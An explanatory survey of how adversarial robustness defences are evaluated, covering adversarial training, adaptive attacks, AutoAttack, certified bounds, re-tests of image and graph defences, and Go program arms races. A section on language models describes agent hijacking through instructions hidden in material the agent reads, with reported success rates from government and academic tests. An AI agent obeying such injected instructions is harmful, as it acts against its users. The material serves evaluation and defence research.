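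The size of the budget, ε, also matters. Mądry and colleagues note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable training attack. With larger budgets, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and masking from one-step training on ImageNet with a budget of 16 brightness levels, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 12 or 16.

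A weak training attack can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained networks with random-start FGSM, and these withstood a much stronger attack than the one used in training. They also computed exact robust accuracy for two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, which was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, because the calculation covers every permitted change to the input. They conclude that a defender can train against a rough approximation of the worst case but still needs strong attacks for testing.

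### Alterations that training leaves out

Even a network that resists every change within its training budget may fail against other changes, sometimes ones that differ only in size. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one value of ε became robust only at that value, so they recommend drawing ε at random for each training image. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost much of its accuracy when the budget rose slightly above 0.3, possibly because its thresholds suited exactly that value.

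Robustness to one kind of change often carries over poorly to others. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against one kind of change at a time, then let the attacker choose the more harmful of two kinds for each image. A network trained against changes of up to 4/255 in the maximum norm was 71.0% accurate against that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also use L1 changes, and to 8.7% when the alternative was small rotations and shifts. A network trained on L1 changes did much better, with 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could use either norm.

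Tramèr and Boneh also prove that in one artificial task, no classifier can resist both. The task has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average lean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

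An attacker who can change every number by 0.04 reverses all the leans and reduces this classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. An attacker who can make changes adding up to 2 barely affects it, because the sum moves only from 200 to 198. A change of 0.04 does not affect a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but a change of 2 turns that feature from +1 to −1. By the theorem, any classifier's error rate under these two budgets averages at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their artificial data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

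Training on several kinds of alteration helps considerably. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both maximum-norm and L1 changes kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose either. It could have kept 66.2% if the two had not conflicted. But the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds, and the defender still has to know which kinds to include. Attackers can also mix alterations that the defender treated separately. A network trained against both noise and rotations was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise.

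In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested defences against changes that the defender had not anticipated. They used 100 ImageNet classes and six attacks that they recommend keeping out of training. One makes L1 changes, and the others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a patterned noise. The changes are optimised to cause errors rather than applied at random. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

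Accuracy figures for different attacks are hard to compare, so Kang and colleagues divide a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that training directly against the same attack achieved, using totals over six attack sizes. A score of 100 means that the network did as well as this specialised training. Some of their results were as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Maximum-norm score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
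|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 norm, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks it had not covered, roughly tripling the held-out score at ε = 4. As ε increased further, the held-out score fell, while the maximum-norm score kept rising for a while. A developer who selected networks by maximum-norm score would choose the one trained at ε = 16, which was less robust to the held-out attacks than the ε = 4 network and had 9.4 points less clean accuracy. The L2 network scored lower than the ε = 16 network on the maximum-norm test but much higher on the held-out attacks.

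### Testing with the training attack

Machine-learning researchers normally detect overfitting by testing on images the model has not seen. This does not detect overfitting to an attack if the test uses the same attack as training. The FGSM-trained network in the first table scored 95.1% under FGSM on 10,000 new images, a sample large enough to estimate that accuracy to within about half a percentage point. Testing on a million images would have made the estimate more precise, but it still would not have measured accuracy under PGD.

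Generating the test examples on another network does not necessarily expose the weakness either. When Mądry and colleagues generated FGSM examples on a separately trained copy of their network, which had also been trained on FGSM examples, the original network still classified 92.2% of them correctly. Such a test uses new images and new weights, but it generates its examples by the same procedure used in training.

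Testing against more attacks helps only if they differ in the relevant way. Kurakin and colleagues found that training with any one-step attack improved robustness to all the one-step attacks they tried. A high score against five one-step attacks could therefore look like broad evidence of robustness, even though the network might still fail against a two-step attack.

Kang and colleagues criticise the assumption that future attacks will come from the same distribution as the training attacks. In their example, advertisers defeat ad blockers trained on one generation of online advertisements by changing pixels in the next. A test on more advertisements from the first generation would not have predicted this.

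### What a fixed-attack test can establish

A high score against a fixed attack shows that the defence usually withstands that attack, with those settings and on that kind of image. This can be useful when the expected attackers reuse a known tool. But the score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how far below it the true value lies. The PGD-trained network's score under PGD was close to what AutoAttack later found, while the first scores for thermometer encoding and the FGSM-trained network were far too high.

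Low accuracy under an attack is conclusive within the threat model, because a better attack cannot restore the lost accuracy. Wong and colleagues used this to decide when to stop FGSM training runs that were failing. During training they measured accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images, and they stopped when it collapsed. For FGSM started from the clean image, stopping early raised the final accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended so soon.

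## How is a defence tested against an adaptive adversary, and what have such tests found?

An adaptive test is an attempt to push a defence's accuracy below the figure its developers claim. The tester studies the finished defence, works out why known attacks do badly against it, and designs an attack to avoid those weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues advise developers who have just finished a defence to try as hard as possible to break it. A failed attack can mean either that the defence works or that the attack contains a mistake. Researchers who have re-tested published defences in this way have usually measured much lower accuracy than the original papers reported. Adversarial training with PGD is the main exception.

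### From a claim to a suspected weakness

The test starts from a claim about the defence that is specific enough to be proved false. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack must stay within the limits stated in the claim. If a defence is claimed to resist only L2 changes of up to 1.5, researchers may learn something useful from an attack that uses maximum-norm changes, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

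The tester also needs the exact defence, preferably as released code and weights. A written description tends to omit details, and rebuilding a defence from one is slow. For their 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing defences as evaluating them.

The next step is to ask why existing attacks might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its source code and wrote down hypotheses before building an attack. Often the best clue was an impossible result. One defence combined several networks using an error-correcting code, and its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel value could move by half the brightness range. With changes that large, an attacker can turn every image grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The reported accuracy was too high because the defence passed the networks' outputs through a chain of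 functions, including two logarithms, that made the gradients numerically unstable, which is a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed those functions from the attack.

Both Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs that an attack is not working properly. A one-step attack may do more damage than an attack with many steps, or random noise may cause errors that the gradient attack missed. Accuracy may also stay above zero however large the permitted change to the input.

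### An objective that tracks success

An attack searches for a change to the input that raises its objective, a number chosen so that raising it should cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many published tests used inconsistent objectives, so even a search that found the highest possible value could have missed a successful attack.

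One defence had a separate detector for each class. The classifier chose the class whose detector gave the highest score, and rejected the input if that score was low. The developers' own adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1, a change that adds 5 to every score raises the attack's objective from 1 to 6, but the classifier still chooses the correct class, which now scores 8.

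Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn. They first raised the target's score relative to the highest other score, then raised the target's score itself to avoid rejection. Adding 5 to every score does not help this attack, because the target still trails by 2. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The researchers had expected this defence to hold up, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

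### Searching until the results level off

A good objective is of little use if the search cannot optimise it. If part of a model has no useful gradient, the tester can replace that part with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but still use the real part to compute predictions. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, and used it against thermometer encoding. If a defence makes random choices, the tester can average the gradient over many draws at each step, which is called expectation over transformation.

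Some defences need a different kind of search. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. The gradient at a single point is therefore almost no guide to the output slightly further away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random points around the image for each gradient estimate, which smoothed out the jumps.

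The search also needs enough computation. The tester should keep the permitted change ε at the value in the claim, but increase the number of steps and starting points until the results level off. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the attack success rate. They see little point in a threat model that allows an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000.

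Tramèr and colleagues applied this procedure to an ensemble of networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong classes. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 against PGD with only ten steps. Each row below adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD with 10 steps, as in the original paper | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
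| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs on each image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, so a tester who used a single run of PGD could have concluded that the result had converged at 10%. Levelling off shows only that one kind of search has stopped improving. The other attack started from a misclassified image far from the original and moved towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The developers had also tried several attacks, but three of them were PGD and close relatives of it, which tend to fail together.

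Testers have no rule for establishing that they have searched enough. When Tramèr and colleagues tested the defence with one detector per class, increasing the attack to 200 steps and ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They took this small drop and the defence's simplicity as reasons to think the accuracy they measured was close to the true value.

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

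After running several attacks, the tester should combine them separately for each input. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and two attacks have these results:

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Accuracy is 67% under either attack, but an adversary who has both can try each one on every image and keep whichever works. Only the third image survives. Writing c(x, a) = 1 if the model is still right about input x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong, the general rule for n inputs is

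$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} c(x,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(x,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single attack succeeds on every input that any of the attacks can break. Adding another attack can lower the left side but never raise it, so a weak attack adds computation but doesn't distort the result. Carlini and colleagues note that the difference is often small in practice. They still recommend scoring by input, partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better under attack A and another under attack B.

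Attacks on randomised defences are harder to score, because the same altered image can fool the model once and fail the next time. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image, they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. They still reduced accuracy on ImageNet from the reported 32.8% to 0%. Randomness can also make a model easier to attack. One classifier tested by Tramèr and colleagues got unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

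### What AutoAttack standardises

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, automates much of this procedure. Two are versions of PGD with different objectives, and both adjust their own step size, which removes a common source of mistakes. Another looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last searches at random without using gradients. Everyone can run the same attacks with the same settings, so the results for different models are easier to compare.

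AutoAttack often lowers a defence's accuracy much further than the developers' own tests do. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a defence that kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' PGD attack. One of AutoAttack's PGD versions lowered this to 8.16%, and the attack that looks for the smallest change lowered it to 0.71%.

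But AutoAttack is a fixed attack, known to anyone who designs a defence after its release. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. The second-decimal rule in the earlier label-leaking example stopped FGSM in this way. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same defences as Tramèr and colleagues, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while a tailored attack broke the defence completely. Testers also can't apply AutoAttack directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. A low score under AutoAttack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a defence that scores well still needs to be tested with a tailored attack.

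### Planting a failure for the attack to find

A tester whose attack fails would like to know whether it could have succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues check this by modifying the defended network so that a harmful change certainly exists, then running the same attack on the modified version. For each test image, the check works as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
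2. Create random altered copies of the image, some well inside the epsilon ball and others exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies and the original image one label and the edge copies another. Confirm that it gets all of them right.
4. Run the original attack on the unaltered image and record whether it finds a permitted change that flips the label.

Every edge copy is an adversarial example for the new network, since it lies within the budget and gets a different label from the original. An attack that finds no adversarial example has therefore missed one that exists. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also run a random search with about the same number of attempts, because passing the test is weak evidence of a good attack if random search passes too.

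Defences with a detector need two versions of the check. The attack must find an altered image that the detector accepts in the first version, and one that the detector rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should fail the other.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but there was no published break of the other two. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the statistics of some layers keep changing, which altered the model's behaviour during the attack. After correcting this and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps, Zimmermann and colleagues found the planted failure every time, and the accuracy of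 the real defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. For the other defence, the original attack had ignored the detector, and a new attack reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the check. One used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack corrected some of the model's existing mistakes. The check cannot detect this error because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search found the planted failure more than 75% of the time, so the check was too easy.

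A failed check doesn't prove an attack is useless either. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95%, which suggests that even better attacks exist. All thirteen original evaluations had overstated robustness, so the result measures how well the check detects bad evaluations, not how common they are.

### Certified lower bounds

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer.

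The proof is simple for the three-number model from earlier, whose weights were (1, −2, 0.5) and whose input scored 0.2. If an attacker may change each number by at most 0.05, the score can fall by at most 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175, which leaves it at 0.025 or more. Therefore, no attack within that budget, known or unknown, can change the label. In a deep network, one common approach passes a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single value. The ranges usually become wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify an input that is robust.

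Certified methods and attacks together put a lower and an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Suppose a certified method covers 400 of 1,000 test images and attacks break 450 others. Robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%, with 150 images undecided. A better attack or a better proof can narrow the range. For the small MNIST networks that Wong and colleagues examined, an exact calculation reduced the range to a single value.

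For larger networks, the gap between certified robustness and the robustness estimated by attacks tends to be wide. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that certified methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defences had far greater estimated robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2022 that certified defences still had not reached the robustness of adversarial training. A certificate applies only to the inputs it covers. Like any test result, it supports a statistical estimate for new inputs but does not guarantee the model's answer on each of them.

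### Re-tests of image defences

Athalye and colleagues re-tested every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Nine papers remained, though one proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples and did not present it as a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on a form of gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. The high failure rate therefore describes all the qualifying papers from that year's conference, not a selection of easy targets.

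The broken defences included several that altered the image before classifying it. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical ones, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy to 9% on CIFAR-10. A group of methods that cropped, compressed or reassembled ImageNet images fell to 0%, from a best accuracy of over 60%. Defense-GAN, a similar cleaning method, was the one defence that was only partly broken, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

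Developers responded by running adaptive tests themselves. Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one. They tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea. All thirteen were less robust than claimed, although most of the developers had attempted an adaptive test. The sample was not random, so it can't give a failure rate for the field, but Tramèr and colleagues did not select the defences by outcome and reported the results for all of them. Developers of twelve of the defences confirmed that the new results were accurate.

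The ensemble described above fell from 48.4% to 0%. These are four more of the results, all on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% |
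| Mixup inference with adversarial training | About 57% | 43.9% |

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, while mixup inference averages the model's outputs over blends of the input with other images. The mixup result is close to the 42.5% that the underlying network achieved without it. ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which gave the same architecture over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to the training attack. If the added defence stops it from finding harmful examples, the network never learns to resist them. Developers who combine a new idea with adversarial training therefore need to compare the result with adversarial training alone.

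Some of the developers' adaptive tests failed because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others used too few steps, and several used objectives that were too complicated to optimise. One defence, for example, rejected images whose predictions changed too much under random noise, as well as images that took too many steps to turn into adversarial examples. Its developers tried to defeat both checks and the classifier with a single four-term objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead created a strongly misclassified image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known techniques.

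Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the techniques behind these defences may help, but that a strong adaptive test has to show it. For example, the network inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy even without adversarial training or its image-reconstruction step, so training on damaged images had apparently made it slightly more robust.

Among the defences re-tested in a similar way, only the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept a high accuracy. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the original claims, although they measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, which means the network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. A later test of a released version of the network with AutoAttack gave an accuracy only about three points lower. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that adversarial training and its variants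 were the only general-purpose defences that researchers had not managed to circumvent.

An evaluation can also be accurate when the defence is weak. The ninth defence in the 2018 re-test, a variant of adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of 16% at about half the usual budget. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, close to the original figure because the defence's developers had already tested it with a strong attack.

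### Graph classifiers

The same problem appears outside image classification. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that add or delete links in a graph to cause errors in networks that classify its points, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and selected seven, usually the most cited in each category. They left out adversarial training, so their results don't apply to it.

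Almost all earlier tests of such defences had used fixed attacks, typically built on an undefended network and then transferred to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of altered links. On average, this area was 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary undefended network, even though the testers had first tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

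One of the seven defences simplifies the graph before classification by keeping only its main structure. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored its robustness on a scale where 0 is the performance of a model that ignores the links and 1 is perfect accuracy. On altered graphs designed for the other models, it scored 0.14 or higher. An attack designed for this defence, which altered links that would survive the simplification, lowered the score to 0.02. That attack took about three days to develop, while an attack on a simpler defence that deletes links between dissimilar points took half an hour. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using their collection of altered graphs as a quick first test, but stress that passing it does not replace testing with an adaptive attack.

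### Language models

Tests of language models have found similar gaps. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post on its tests of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that specialists developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time.

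The institute also found that trying each attack only once understated the risk. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed later. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repeating an attack on a language model is equivalent to running PGD from several starting points, and the higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry.

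In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% against most of the twelve language-model defences they tested, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the procedure is harder to apply to language models, mainly because success is less clearly defined. For an image classifier, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change stays within ε, and a computer can check both conditions exactly. For a language model asked to produce something harmful, there is usually no agreed limit on how the attacker may write the prompt, and people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Testers often use another language model as a judge, which can also make mistakes. An attack might then raise the judge's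 score without getting any useful harmful information, just as the detector attack raised its objective without changing the classifier's answer.

Agent hijacking avoids part of this difficulty, because testers can specify a forbidden action in advance, such as sending a particular email, and check whether the agent carried it out. They still have no equivalent of the epsilon ball. Nobody can list every instruction an attacker might hide in a document, so a low attack success rate depends even more on how hard and imaginatively the testers searched.

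## What happens when defender and adversary both keep adapting?

Most of the re-tests described so far ended after one adaptive attack on a finished defence. Some researchers have run more rounds, with each side adapting to the other's latest changes. In these experiments, attack success usually rises after the adversary adapts and falls after the defender does. Training against a known attack often stops it, but a newly trained adversary can usually still get past the defence.

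### An arms race over queries

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) trains attacks and defences in turn on CIFAR-10. The attacker is black-box and sees only the label the model returns for each query. In each test episode, the attacker tries to get a particular wrong label for a given image. It starts from a different image that already gets this label and makes it gradually more like the given one, without losing the label. The two images start an average of 20.01 apart in the L2 norm, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if it reduces this distance to 3 or less within 5,000 queries. Every result comes from the same 100 episodes.

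The researchers used two attacks, BAGS and HSJA. BAGS is a random search in which each query tests a possible improvement on the best image so far. HSJA uses most of its queries to estimate the direction of the boundary between the two labels.

The defence uses a separate network, trained to ignore noise and simple transformations, to compare each incoming image with the last one it flagged as part of an attack. If the two are close enough, it returns the model's second choice of label instead of the first. Refusing to answer would have shown the attacker that the attack had been detected. The defence does not change the classifier's weights, so it is not adversarial training, but the researchers also ran every test on an adversarially trained classifier.

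Both sides adapt through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. The attacker learns settings such as step sizes, while the defender learns how close two images must be to count as part of the same attack. About half the queries come from simulated ordinary users, and the defender isn't told which. These are the attack success rates for the classifier without adversarial training:

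| Attack and defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, fixed defence | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive attack, same fixed defence | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed attack, adapted defence | 0% | 0% |
| Attack re-optimised against that defence, now frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Defence retrained against that attack, now frozen | 0% | 0% |
| Both learning, best case for the attack | 5% | 23% |
| Both learning, best case for the defence | 0% | 1% |

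The rates swing because one side learns while the other stays frozen. The learner can look for the best reply to a single strategy, and training doesn't reward it for finding a reply that also works against others. When the opponent starts learning again, it learns to beat that reply. Moving last can't hurt in a zero-sum game, as the order-of-moves inequality showed, and here the rate for BAGS was 0% or 30% depending on which side moved last. An operator who releases this defence and leaves it unchanged should expect roughly the 30% rate, because the 0% applies only to an operator who has already retrained against the attack in use.

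The rise to 30% was only partly due to better settings. The adapted defence had resisted the attackers' existing methods, so from that row on the researchers also let the attackers transform each image before submitting it, for example by rotating or shifting it. The transformations interfered with HSJA's estimates of the boundary, which probably explains why its success rate reached only 2%. HSJA still made some progress that the success rate doesn't reflect. Its average remaining distance fell from 15.56 to 10.69, still well above the threshold of 3.

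A hundred episodes are enough to establish the largest differences but not the small ones. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 40% for 30 successes in 100 episodes, and it extends up to 3.6% for no successes. So BAGS did improve, but HSJA's rise from 0% to 2% could be chance. These intervals account only for the choice of images, and training the same agents again could give quite different results. The last two rows of the table come from a single set-up, and the researchers chose the best outcome for each side after trying up to 30 combinations of settings and rewards per scenario. HSJA's success rate was 23% in one row and 1% in the other. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that the rates level off over successive adaptations, but acknowledge that theory does not guarantee this when both sides learn at once.

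The 0% success rate after retraining also applied only to the researchers' own attacks. When they tested the retrained defence against OARS, an adaptive attack from another team, the HSJA-based version succeeded in 50% of episodes. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 5%.

Adversarial training helped when combined with the active defence. BAGS's success rate fell from 30% to 9%, and HSJA's fell from 23% to 12%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 87.8%, whereas the active defence lowered it by at most about 0.3 points. Without the active defence, HSJA succeeded in 100% of episodes on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained classifier. But the success threshold of 3 is very generous to the attacker, since researchers commonly use an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. HSJA ended an average of 0.41 from the original image on the ordinary classifier and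 0.75 on the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training would probably have looked much more useful with a threshold of 0.5.

### Go programs and newly trained adversaries

A simple strategy called the cyclic attack beat KataGo, the leading open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. Amateur players can easily avoid this trap, and they beat the adversary because it is otherwise so weak. It should be easier to build a robust system in Go, where the rules limit an attacker to legal moves and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Some of the researchers who found the attack later studied defences.

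In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs. After each defence was complete, they trained new adversaries against it. These adversaries could query the program's neural network on any position but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and the developer started a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, from positions that the cyclic attack produces. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. For the third defence, they built a new program without adversarial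 training. It used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's, to test whether the convolutional network was causing the weakness.

The adversaries' win rates depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in visits to possible future positions. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

| Defended program | Old adversary | New adversary, 4,096 visits | New adversary, 65,536 visits |
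|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Not given | 78% |

For the December 2023 program and the vision transformer, the old adversary is the original cyclic attack. For the May 2024 program, it is the adversary that won 65% of games against the December version. KataGo's developer then added that adversary's positions to the training games. For the nine-round program, the old adversaries are those from earlier rounds.

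Every defence did well against the old attack and badly against a new one. Most of the new attacks used the same ring with a differently shaped group inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes rather than the general danger. One adversary used a different attack, which led the December 2023 program to give up two stones needlessly and left it unable to recapture. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developer added positions from this attack to the training data too, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 program.

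Some attacks win far less often when the program searches for longer. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the nine-round program without using any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The repeated training had therefore made the program harder to attack at high visits, where the original cyclic attack had generalised quickly. The win rates in the table may understate the programs' weaknesses. An adversary trained against the May 2024 program later won 35% of games against the December 2023 program at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained against the December 2023 program itself won 27%.

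In Go, stopping a known attack takes far less computation than finding a new one. The original cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train. In the first of the nine rounds, the defended program's results against this adversary had already levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training. Over the whole arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. But an attacker can still need much less computation than the program it attacks. The last adversary in the nine rounds used 26% as much computation as the defended program used in total, and the one that won 81% of games at 512 visits used 5%. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust, but this would require a way to generate attacks with much less computation.

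The nine rounds also seem to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended original won 66% of its games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had chosen the share of games against the adversary after early experiments suggested that a similar mixture would preserve the program's general strength. They also note that robustness and ordinary strength do not fundamentally conflict in Go. The training procedure can therefore reduce ordinary performance even when the task does not require such a loss.

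### Updating a released classifier

An operator can also plan in advance to update a model after release. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge defences partly by how well they recover, a property they call adversarial resilience. They motivate this with a benchmark of many kinds of alteration, on which the best defence was only 3.3% accurate against the worst of them. Their definition has four requirements:

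- The error rate on previously seen kinds of attack stays below a set limit.
- The error rate on a new kind stays below a second limit, which may be higher.
- Within a set time after the new kind appears, the defender brings its error rate below the first limit.
- The error rate on ordinary inputs stays low throughout.

The definition assumes that an attack stays available once it has appeared, so an update that stops a new attack but makes the model vulnerable to an old one again does not count as recovery. Dai and colleagues also distinguish a defender who knows exactly how a new attack alters images from one who has only seen examples of the altered images. Knowing the exact method makes the defender's task easier.

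Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) test the easier case in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first train a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially against L2 changes of up to 0.5. They then introduce three more kinds of alteration, one at a time: small spatial distortions, maximum-norm changes of up to 8/255, and colour changes. After each one, the defender fine-tunes the existing model for ten epochs instead of retraining from scratch.

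Their method also adds a penalty to the training loss, based on how far an alteration can move the model's raw output scores. They justify the penalty with a bound on the difference between the model's average losses under two kinds of alteration, which holds with high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\;M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here d₁(x) is the furthest the first kind of alteration can move the scores for image x from their clean values, and d₂(x) is the same for the second kind. M limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither kind of alteration can move the scores far, a model that resists one must do almost as well against the other. But during initial training the defender can reduce only d₁, because the second kind of alteration isn't known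 yet, so the theorem can't guarantee resistance to a new attack.

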